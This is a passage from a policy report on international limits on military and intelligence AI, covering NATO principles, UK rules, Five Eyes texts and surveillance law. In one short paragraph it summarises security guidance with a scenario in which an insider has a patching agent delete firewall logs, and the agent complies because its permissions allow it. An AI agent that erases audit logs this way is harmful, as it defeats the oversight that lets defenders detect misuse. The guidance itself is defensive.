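AI's role in that strike is much less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

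Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. The public record does not show whether any software proposed the school as a target.

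If the press reports are right, the A Coruña principles would have addressed some of the causes better than others.

| Reported cause | Closest A Coruña principle | What the law of war already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Protect data from compromise or manipulation; nothing on data that is merely old | Do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Ignored warnings | Set up incident reporting, clear chains of command and reviews after operations | Call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian |
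| Over-reliance on AI | Software should support human judgement; train users to know its limits | Planners and commanders must take precautions, whatever tools they use |

The United States had declined to endorse these principles three weeks earlier. It had endorsed similar ones in 2023 and 2024, under an earlier administration. None of the texts has a provision for what happens when a government stops supporting the principles.

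The principles do not require anyone to answer to other states for a breach. The REAIM text assigns responsibility to states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms", but it creates no body that can receive a complaint or demand an audit trail. Within the United States, the Pentagon investigates its own strikes, and Congress can question officials.

Unlike the voluntary texts, the laws of war oblige attackers to take feasible precautions. If the attackers failed to do so, their state would be responsible under international law, although Iran would still need a court with jurisdiction to hear the claim. Individuals are harder to prosecute, since an honest mistake based on bad information is not normally a war crime. The voluntary texts impose no duties on Palantir or Anthropic beyond the general invitation to industry.

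The prohibition sketched above might not have saved the school either. It requires evidence from outside the AI system, but an officer who checked the same outdated file would have confirmed the mistake. To address the reported failure, the rule would also need to limit how old the evidence can be, for example by requiring an image from the past week. A rule aimed only at AI can fail to prevent the ordinary intelligence failures that AI allows an army to repeat more quickly.

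The prohibition would have made more difference afterwards, because investigators could have asked for the officer's name and the dated evidence, and a missing record would itself have been a breach. At present, outsiders have to wait for the Pentagon to decide how much to publish.

### Do voluntary texts build norms or replace them?

Voluntary texts can help lead to firmer rules. Much of the first General Assembly resolution came from the Seoul Blueprint, and the resolution led to the Secretary-General's report and then to the Geneva exchanges. Each step brought in more governments, including many that had never considered what they wanted from military AI. The working groups under the Political Declaration also dealt with practical questions that any treaty would have to address, such as how to test a system. Armies can start applying the principles immediately, while treaty negotiations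 may last a decade.

One concern is that governments will treat the principles as sufficient. A defence minister who has endorsed three documents on responsible AI can claim to be acting without giving up any capability. The Secretary-General's report records another concern, that initiatives outside the UN may fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive talks. After three summits, the REAIM texts still contain no limit that would clearly stop an army from doing something it wants to do, and the expert commission's one proposal for a binding limit was dropped.

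Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama all endorsed the A Coruña principles and, nine months later, helped lead the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. They evidently saw the principles as an addition to a treaty, which suggests that voluntary texts don't usually displace treaties.

At the November 2026 conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, but earlier that year it had declined to endorse the voluntary text in A Coruña and stayed away from the exchanges in Geneva. It seems to object to international limits of either kind, so replacing treaty proposals with voluntary principles might not win its support.

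## NATO's principles of responsible use

In October 2021, before the first REAIM summit, NATO members adopted an AI strategy with six "Principles of Responsible Use" for military AI. The principles cover the alliance's own bodies and its members' armed forces. They are a political commitment about governments' own conduct and do not prohibit any particular use.

### What the six principles ask

Under NATO's 2021 strategy, members commit to following the principles throughout the life of any AI application they develop or consider deploying. The table applies each principle to a hypothetical program that finds enemy artillery in drone video.

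| Principle | What it requires | What the artillery program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | A check that the army's planned use is legal |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | An officer who answers for acting on its output |
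| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can adequately understand, with methods and sources open to review | Records that let a reviewer see why it flagged a vehicle |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them | New tests before an army that trained it on summer footage uses it in snow |
| Governability | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | An operator who can switch it off when it starts flagging tractors |
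| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | A check for errors that are more common in one region's vehicles |

Five of the six NATO principles resemble those the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The strategy calls the six principles a baseline for allies and states that they do not affect existing obligations, so the lawfulness principle adds no new legal duty.

The wording on responsibility does not require a person to judge each attack. An army could comply by naming a commander who answers for an autonomous weapon, even if nobody approved its individual targets.

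Governability is the principle closest to a yes-or-no test, since a weapon that nobody could stop when it malfunctioned would seem to breach it. But the strategy mentions disengagement and deactivation only as examples of steps an army could take, so a government might argue that a timer that crashes a munition after 30 minutes would satisfy the principle.

The reliability principle is hard to apply to frontier AI. The artillery program has a use case that is easy to define, but a general-purpose model might both draft supply plans and suggest targets. An army that took the principle seriously would test each use separately and forbid staff to use the model for anything else. That could be a meaningful restriction, although each army would decide for itself which uses to allow.

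### Autonomous weapons and frontier models

In a separate 2022 implementation plan for autonomous systems, NATO applied the six principles to systems that use AI and aligned itself with the guiding principles that CCW members endorsed in 2019. Neither set of principles bans any weapon. Much of the plan is about getting the technology into service. Allies are to deploy "systems of systems" together, such as networks of drones and sensors from several countries, and to hold regular exercises that lead to wider use. NATO describes its work as complementary to guidelines "agreed or to be agreed" in the CCW, so members could bring the September 2026 rules from Geneva into allied practice.

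NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 covers frontier models, which the 2021 text did not mention. Allies called it "vital" to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable, but described the safety concerns as "significant, particularly for military use". They responded with more testing and an effort to shape international norms. They also said that accountability in teams of humans and machines deserved attention, but set no rule for it. The revision kept the six principles and added no prohibition.

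### How the principles take effect

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and AI Review Board, with one expert from each member state, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. The board produces guidance, develops a certification standard and gives members a place to exchange views. NATO's published description of the board does not give it the power to reject a system.

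Within NATO's own bodies, project owners periodically assess whether their projects follow the principles. heise online lists Palantir's Maven and FELIX, a decision-support tool, among the systems in use at NATO, so the people running those projects would be reviewing themselves. National armed forces, which own most of the alliance's weapons, may adopt the board's recommendations "on a voluntary basis". The board must ensure that its work does not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

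The board began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO planned it as a process standard, which can confirm that a developer took the right steps but not that an army's intended use is acceptable. In July 2024, half a year after the deadline, the revised strategy still treated certification as an area where NATO needed to develop recommendations.

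NATO relies on national centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence innovation, to test AI applications. These centres should be able to determine whether an application is safe and follows the principles. NATO has also promised to assess the risks before it deploys AI itself.

The principles are also meant to influence procurement, since the 2024 strategy encourages industry to build systems that follow them. The NATO Defence Planning Process, through which members agree on the forces and equipment each will provide, has a stronger influence on what they buy. The strategy calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into allied forces through that process. NATO could therefore notice if a member was slow to adopt AI, but the published texts give it no comparable way to find out whether a member had ignored the principles.

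### Britain's rules in practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its own five principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They overlap with NATO's, but human-centricity adds a duty to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This requirement could become a red line if the ministry defined a minimum level of involvement for every context.

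The detailed rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It sets requirements for ethical oversight, safety, security and assurance, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The directive applies mainly to the government. In its cover note, the ministry says it is essential to embrace AI "at pace" and equally important to assure Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely.

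Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so British forces can train their systems on battlefield data. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two militaries work together.

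The principles would affect both partnerships. Under the reliability principle, for example, a model trained on trench warfare in eastern Ukraine should be tested again before British forces use it in the Norwegian Arctic. In the American partnership, some people in Westminster fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on technology Britain depends on. NATO's governability principle requires that a system can be shut down when it behaves in unintended ways, but it does not address what happens if a foreign government or supplier shuts it down for political reasons.

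Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain implements military AI. They warn that rapid investment without such safeguards could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. Their proposals would set conditions on the use of AI but would not rule out any particular use.

Outsiders have only limited evidence of how well the ministry applies its rules. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request revealed this lack of central tracking and showed that individual staff are left to verify the AI's output. This suggests that the ministry would struggle to trace AI's influence on some of its decisions. It does not show that controls on weapons are equally loose, because writing a policy paper is much less dangerous than choosing a target.

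In *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors raise concerns about human control. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether those concerns are justified.

Procurement may be the weakest point in applying these principles. Britain's purchasing system was designed for ships, tanks and aircraft, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that an AI system's behaviour can change after delivery and that buyers need specialists to tell whether it works. Recent reforms have made purchasing faster but may not have solved these problems. If a supplier updates a targeting model every month, a test the ministry ran before signing the contract soon loses much of its value.

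### The Ankara declaration

NATO's leaders, meeting in Ankara, issued a declaration on 8 July 2026. In its only sentence on AI, they announced that allies are "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models" (NATO, 2026). The declaration sets no limit on how allies may use those models and mentions neither the six principles nor responsible use.

This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the leaders left out a great deal else. The declaration has six clauses, compared with nearly forty points in 2024, according to DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). It does not withdraw the principles, but the leaders used their one sentence on AI to promise adoption. The Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* lists the cloud and the AI models as NATO's next tasks and warns that agreement may be harder to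 reach.

### Has anyone in NATO proposed a ban?

As of December 2026, no outright prohibition appears in NATO's two AI strategies, its autonomy plan, the description of the review board or the Ankara declaration. In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on meaningful human control that outlines ways to oversee military AI (GovConExec, 2026). The report is a study and does not bind members.

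The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where lawmakers from member countries debate and make recommendations, has also concentrated on responsible use. Its 2024 resolution on military AI is titled "Harnessing opportunities of the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the military domain" (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2024). In an October 2025 resolution on uncrewed warfare, the Assembly warned governments not to overlook international law, ethics and binding rules of engagement in the rush to deploy new systems (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2025). It urged them to make ethical and legal guidelines effective "on the ground" but did not ask for a ban. At the Assembly's November 2026 meeting in Berlin, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte listed his priorities as defence investment, industrial production, support for Ukraine and the resilience of society, according to *Rutte stresses NATO progress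 in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Some member governments have gone further. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control and promised to seek an international ban (Oktenli, 2026, *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*). That coalition has since left office. Belgium joined the push for a binding protocol at the CCW conference in November 2026. Both countries pursued these limits through the UN talks. The European Parliament has also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), but it has no authority over NATO.

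### Would shared systems need shared limits?

Allies that connect their weapons to the same network have a practical reason to agree on limits. Oktenli imagines three allies with different rules. One requires a person to authorise every attack, another lets weapons attack on their own within an approved area, and the third treats the same action as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. If the first country's radar finds a target and the second country's drone destroys it automatically, the first country has helped carry out an attack that its own rules forbid. Responsibility could fall on the drone's owner, the radar's owner or the commander who configured the network, and nobody has settled in advance which.

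NATO has coped with different national rules before. In Afghanistan, governments attached "caveats" to their troops that restricted how commanders could use them. But a caveat works only if someone has time to apply it. NATO's targeting procedure has phases at which a commander makes a decision, and Oktenli argues that autonomous weapons are designed to move faster than this procedure. He concedes that the problem has not yet caused a live crisis.

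His solution is for each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold and record which one it had used. Any participant could then, in effect, impose a red line on the shared network without a treaty. But a strict rule might stop the network from shooting down a missile when it has only seconds to act. A more permissive ally could also disconnect its drones and attack alone. The arrangement would therefore do more to keep cautious allies out of attacks they object to than to prevent those attacks.

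Shared software can cause problems even when a person approves each strike. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that an AI algorithm identified the target in the Minab school strike and that human oversight failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. NATO also uses Maven, so a European officer could have to check a similar recommendation under similar pressure.

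NATO decides by consensus, so a common prohibition would need American consent, which looks unlikely at present. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that competition with China has led Washington to abandon many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites the Pentagon's new AI strategy and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, that calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI. The United States also adopted its "any lawful use" policy in January 2026 and declined to endorse the A Coruña text a month later. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with NATO's principles, but this now looks like a less safe assumption.

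The disagreement extends beyond American politics. The German Marshall Fund (2026) finds that the United States and its allies still lack a foundational standard for military AI and that their views on targeting have diverged. NATO expert bodies refer to "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States rejects. European governments agree on this idea in principle but differ in practice, as the title of the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) puts it.

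Fear of Russia is another obstacle. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. The attack shows why people want a ban, but it also gives NATO's eastern members a reason not to give up weapons that Russia already uses. ICDS wants European allies to speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and to be able to use advanced models without American help.

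How justified this fear is depends on what a red line would prohibit. Giving up all autonomous weapons could leave allies exposed to drone swarms that human operators cannot stop in time. A ban on autonomous attacks on people in towns would weaken their defences much less, because they could still shoot down drones and missiles automatically. NATO members could also agree on such a limit for shared systems only, leaving each country free to set rules for its other systems.

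A smaller group of members could act without waiting for all 32. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* suggests "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for NATO and the European Union, which would add another principle. European governments could go further by writing a prohibition into the contracts for systems they buy together. But while they depend on American companies for the most capable models, those companies, and perhaps the US government, would have to accept the terms.

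## Five Eyes partners: joint statements on AI and the limits on surveillance

The Five Eyes partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement to share intercepted communications. In 2026 the five countries issued three joint texts on AI, in which they advise organisations on security, warn about hostile states and promise to work more closely with AI companies. None of the texts is legally binding, and none includes a use of AI that the governments will give up.

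### What the partners issued in 2026

On 1 May six cyber security agencies, two of them American, published guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision (CISA (2026)). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)) tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

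The advice is for governments, among others, and the agencies note that AI agents already operate in the defence sector. It covers two security risks: an attacker hijacking an agent, and the agent misbehaving. Taken literally, it would keep AI agents away from intercepted private messages, which are among the most sensitive data. But an agency could avoid both risks and still use an obedient agent to read a whole city's email.

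On 22 June the heads of the same agencies warned that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges business leaders, including software vendors, to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse their response to a breach.

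The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* lists each signatory's parent agency. In all five countries, that includes the signals intelligence agency, which protects domestic networks but also breaks into foreign ones, a role the statement does not mention. The agency heads predict that AI will bring more "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, but they do not promise to report the ones their own organisations find. They also do not mention the voluntary UN norms on state cyber operations.

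The third text came from the ministers for home affairs, interior and security, who met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) appeared on 28 August and lists AI among five priorities. The UK government's summary of the previous year's meeting, *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025), does not list AI among its topics.

According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers "discussed" which characteristics of an AI model "may require additional government scrutiny". They did not list those characteristics or say that they had agreed on any. The scrutiny would fall on models, and so mainly on the companies that build them. The ministers were firmer on access, committing to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" and to preserve lawful access to data for investigating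 the most serious crimes.

| Text | Commitment or advice | Whom it addresses | Does it limit the five governments' own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May guidance | Give AI agents only low-risk tasks and narrow access | Companies, infrastructure operators and governments | Only as security advice |
| June statement | Patch faster, restrict access, prepare for breaches | Companies | No |
| August communiqué | Deter, detect and respond to state threats, which AI amplifies | Adversaries | No |
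| August communiqué | Discuss which models may need more scrutiny | AI developers, in effect | No |
| August communiqué | Enable timely access to frontier models | The five governments and companies | No, it would widen their use |
| August communiqué | Maintain lawful access to data | The five governments and companies | No, it preserves a power |
| August communiqué | Ensure "safe, secure and responsible application" of AI | The five governments | It is a principle and rules nothing out |

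The last row shows the closest the partners came to a joint promise about their own conduct. But the people who agreed to it in Sydney do not control much of the surveillance it might apply to, because in most of the five countries the signals intelligence agency answers to a different minister.

### What the oversight bodies have said

Some press reports wrongly credited the June statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC). NDTV, for example, called it an unusual warning from the alliance's "intelligence oversight bodies". The official copies carry the names of six cyber security officials and do not mention FIORC, and their subject is what businesses should do about hackers. The mistake matters because FIORC's members inspect intelligence agencies, so a warning from them might have concerned how those agencies use AI.

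According to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*, members met in London in October 2025 and compared national approaches to overseeing AI. British technical advisers led a session on large language models and on judging proportionality while an AI system is still in development. The members agreed to keep sharing good practice, but they published no common standard and asked for no prohibition. Their next meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026.

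The national bodies have gone further on their own. Jessup's *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024) examined the use of AI by six Australian agencies. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which authorises and inspects surveillance, has said that during inspections it mainly wants to learn whether AI lets the authorities investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on privacy, including that of people who were never the target (IPCO, 2025).

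New Zealand's inspector-general published the most informative account. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley 2026) found that the country's two intelligence agencies had been cautious, using AI to sort large or messy collections of data for human analysts. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. The agencies could change this practice without asking Parliament, and New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly mention AI. An agency needs a warrant to bug a house and have a model analyse the recordings, but Horsley explains that the warrant authorises the intrusion and "not the use of AI as such".

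### Why surveillance is the hard case

Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing information about large numbers of people without a specific reason to suspect each one. Intelligence partners find it harder to limit than nuclear launches or autonomous weapons, because searching other people's communications is much of their partnership's purpose.

All five countries protect their own people from surveillance better than they protect foreigners. Canada's signals agency may not direct its activities at Canadians or anyone in Canada. In New Zealand, a minister alone can approve a warrant to spy on a foreigner, but an independent commissioner must also agree if the target is a New Zealander. British analysts need a specific warrant to read a person's messages collected in bulk if that person is known to be in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, but not if the person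 is elsewhere.

The American example is the most debated. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. When an American emails a target, the government gets that message too. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how agencies then search the collected communications for Americans by name or email address without the warrant they would need to demand the same messages from a provider.

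Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, for the first time since it passed the law in 2008. Collection continued because the court's existing certifications run until March 2027. CBS News reported debate about what a lapse would mean in practice (*A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*, 2026). A month later, lawmakers appeared in no rush to restore it (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026).

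Intelligence sharing complicates these national rules. A Canadian in Toronto is a foreigner to the other four partners' agencies. If one of them collected her messages under its weaker rules for foreigners and passed them to Ottawa, the Canadian government could obtain material that its own signals agency could not have deliberately collected. The partners have a convention against targeting each other's citizens, but it is not a published treaty. In 2013 the *Guardian* reported, from leaked documents, that Britain had agreed in 2007 to let the NSA keep and analyse data on Britons that it had collected incidentally.

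Courts and overseers have found failures in intelligence sharing. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the country's rules for receiving NSA data had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them during the case. In January 2016 Canada revealed that it had suspended some sharing of metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) because its software had failed to disguise Canadians' identities properly before the data went to partners. Both episodes concerned data that people and fairly simple programs would search. FIORC's members discussed the oversight of such sharing in London, but each can inspect only its own country's agencies. The practice that reassured Horsley does not bind the partners that receive New Zealand's data, so a partner could run a shared set of intercepts through a system that scores every person in them.

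A shortage of analysts used to give private messages some protection, as it did for records bought from data brokers. Most innocent messages went unread even when the rules allowed analysts to read them. Keyword searches reduced the work, but they missed people who avoided the obvious words and returned many jokes and song lyrics. A language model can search by meaning, for example to find everyone who seems angry about a new tax and is thinking of joining a protest.

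### The cost of reading a million conversations

A rough calculation shows how much of that protection has gone. Suppose an agency already holds the text of a million conversations, each 1,500 words long, about the length of a ten-minute phone call. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs six minutes for each conversation and costs $60 an hour including overheads. A model processes each conversation as about 2,000 tokens, or fragments of text, and writes a 100-token note on it.

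The prices used here are what Anthropic charged for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large one, Claude Opus 4.5, when it released them in late 2025. Models of similar ability have since become cheaper, so these prices are probably too high for December 2026.

| | Analysts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100,000 hours | 2 billion tokens read, 100 million written | The same |
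| Price | $60 an hour | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written | $5 and $25 |
| Total | $6 million | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Per conversation | $6 | A quarter of a cent | 1.25 cents |

The small model is 2,400 times cheaper than the analysts. The analysts would also need about 56 working years, while a data centre could finish in hours or days. Phone calls would cost more because a machine has to transcribe them first. Transcription would add $60,000, or 1 percent of the analysts' bill, at the price of $0.006 a minute that OpenAI set for its service in 2023.

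The comparison leaves out the cost of running models on secure computers, which is higher than that of a commercial service, and the cost of collection and storage, which an intelligence agency has to pay whether people or models do the reading. Agencies also never planned to have people read everything.

Checking the model's results would also cost money. Suppose 100 of the million conversations are relevant. If the model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, analysts will receive about 10,090 conversations, of which fewer than one in a hundred is relevant. Reading them would take about 1,000 hours and cost $60,000, far more than the model itself. An agency would therefore still need more staff to investigate more people carefully, but no longer to screen them. A government that did not care about mistakes could act on the flags without checking them, for instance by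 refusing 10,000 people a passport.

### Existing limits and their exemptions

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the broadest binding rule, and all five partners are parties to the Covenant. The article protects everyone, including foreigners, from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy or correspondence. But under Article 2 a state owes these rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long interpreted this to mean that the Covenant does not apply to its actions abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, disagrees, and in 2014 it told the United States to make its surveillance comply with Article 17 whatever the nationality or location of the people affected.

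Article 17 has two other weaknesses as a red line. Whether surveillance is "arbitrary" is a matter of judgement, so a state can nearly always argue that its programme is proportionate to a threat. The Committee also cannot enforce its findings, and individuals can complain to it about Australia, Canada and New Zealand but not about Britain or the United States, which have not accepted the complaints procedure.

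The 2022 OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities deals with intelligence work much more directly. All 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted it with the European Union, so it covers all five partners. Its seven principles are that access should have a legal basis, a legitimate aim, prior approval, rules for handling the data, transparency, oversight and some form of redress. It is a political declaration meant mainly to reassure countries that their citizens' data would be safe with companies in other member states.

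The Declaration's principle on legitimate aims comes close to setting a red line. Under it, governments do not seek access to personal data to suppress or burden criticism or dissent, or to disadvantage people solely because of characteristics such as ethnicity. The five partners have therefore endorsed a limit on the purpose of surveillance, similar to the ban on AI monitoring of political beliefs that The Future Society's experts asked for in London three years later. But the Declaration covers data that companies hold. It does not clearly cover signals that agencies intercept themselves, and it was not written with AI analysis in mind.

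The newer agreements on AI deliberately exclude this field. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada followed in February 2025. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition relies on states' existing obligations under the Covenant and similar treaties, so it creates no new duties for intelligence agencies.

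The EU's AI Act shows what a national-security exemption can allow. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnap victim or stopping a terrorist attack. Police who used a city's cameras to identify everyone at an opposition rally would probably break the ban, but an intelligence service could do the same without breaching the Act, because the Act exempts national security. None of the five partners belongs to the EU, so the ban does not bind their police.

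| Baseline | Binding? | Which partners it covers | National-security activity | Does it protect foreigners abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 17 | Yes | All five | Covered | Disputed, mainly by the United States |
| OECD Declaration, 2022 | No | All five | Covered, for data that companies hold | In part |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for states that ratify it | Britain, Canada and the United States have signed | Parties may leave it out | Adds nothing for intelligence work |
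| EU AI Act | Yes, inside the EU | None | Excluded | Adds nothing for intelligence work |

Judges have set firmer limits in Europe. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but it required safeguards from start to finish and found that Britain's earlier system did not have enough of them. The Court described bulk interception as a process that interferes more with privacy at each stage, from automatic filtering to an analyst reading somebody's messages. AI makes that scheme harder to apply because a model can now analyse a message at the filtering stage about as well as the analyst would at the end. The Court's judgments bind only Britain among the five partners.

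### The agencies' case and the critics' reply

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to want broad powers. Terrorist cells and foreign spies are rarely known in advance, so an agency that may search only for people it already suspects will miss some of the most dangerous ones. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) describes Section 702 as a tool seen as vital for preventing attacks and catching foreign spies. AI also increases the volume of threats. The ministers in Sydney reported that terrorists can misuse AI for propaganda, fundraising and planning, and that AI largely drives the rapid growth in online fraud.

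Supporters of these powers can also argue that AI protects privacy. If a model discards 99 percent of intercepted messages before anyone sees them, fewer people read private messages than if analysts had sampled them by hand. The New Zealand agencies' use of AI for triage fits that description.

In Britain, an independent review by David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, found some of the agencies' requests reasonable. In 2023 he recommended changes to give the agencies "useful extra agility", and in 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson also expected AI and other changes to require a wholly new surveillance law for the 2030s.

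Critics want agencies to go to a judge before looking at a citizen's messages. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) insisted that Section 702 be renewed only with a warrant requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a bipartisan bill that would require warrants except in emergencies. The group argues that investigators who have good reason to think an American is involved in a plot can probably satisfy a judge anyway.

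The critics have the better evidence on this point. In 2023 the government's own privacy watchdog reported that the agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the programme overall. Two of the watchdog's five members dissented, and it has since lost too many members to publish another such report. The watchdog did consider collecting foreigners' messages valuable, so its finding does not undermine the agencies' case for doing so.

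American courts disagree about whether searching data already collected under Section 702 needs its own justification. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that searching the database is constitutionally separate from collecting the data. A lower court in the same case later ruled that searching for an American requires a warrant, comparing this to the warrant police need to search a phone they have lawfully seized. The court that supervises Section 702 has taken a different view. AI makes the question more urgent, because if a model scans every message in the database for suspicious ones, it is unclear whether that counts as a search for each person in it.

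The claim that machine reading is less intrusive is only partly convincing. Nobody is embarrassed when a model reads a message and immediately deletes it. But a model that writes a note on each conversation creates a permanent, searchable file on people whom no analyst would have had time to notice. People who expect such files may also avoid saying some things that are lawful. The claim is strongest for systems that discard what they do not flag, and the agencies could strengthen it by promising to discard that material.

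A warrant rule would also give foreigners no new protection. The proposed American reforms protect Americans, as do the surveillance clauses in AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon. For foreigners, the most useful precedent is an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022, after the EU's highest court had twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The order forbids American signals intelligence aimed at suppressing dissent or disadvantaging people because of their race or religion, whatever the target's nationality. The United States accepted that limit because transatlantic trade depended on the data, but a later president can revoke the order.

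The five partners could turn that purpose limit into a joint red line on AI. Each would promise not to use a model to identify or rank people of any nationality because of their political opinions or lawful protest, and not to request or accept such an analysis from another partner. The ban on accepting one would prevent an agency from using a partner's weaker rules for foreigners to get around its own limits. The agencies could still search for terrorists and spies, and would lose little that they say they want.

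The partners would still have to agree on what counts as a political opinion. The ministers in Sydney named "violent mixed ideologies" among the terrorist threats, and a model used to find violent members of a movement would also have to read the messages of peaceful supporters. An agency could describe nearly any such search as counter-terrorism. A stricter rule could bar it from keeping any information about people the model did not flag as violent, but some of those people would be future attackers, and the agencies would probably resist the rule.

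## General lists of AI red lines: from the Global Call to the Manchester Compact

Other proposals set limits on AI as a whole, not just on one kind of weapon or surveillance. A civil-society campaign published the best-known list in September 2025. In the autumn of 2026 the UN's human rights chief appealed for red lines, France gathered signatures for a declaration on AI safety, and Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. The campaign's list includes several bans on government actions. The French and British texts contain no such bans, and most of their demands apply to the companies that build AI.

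### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

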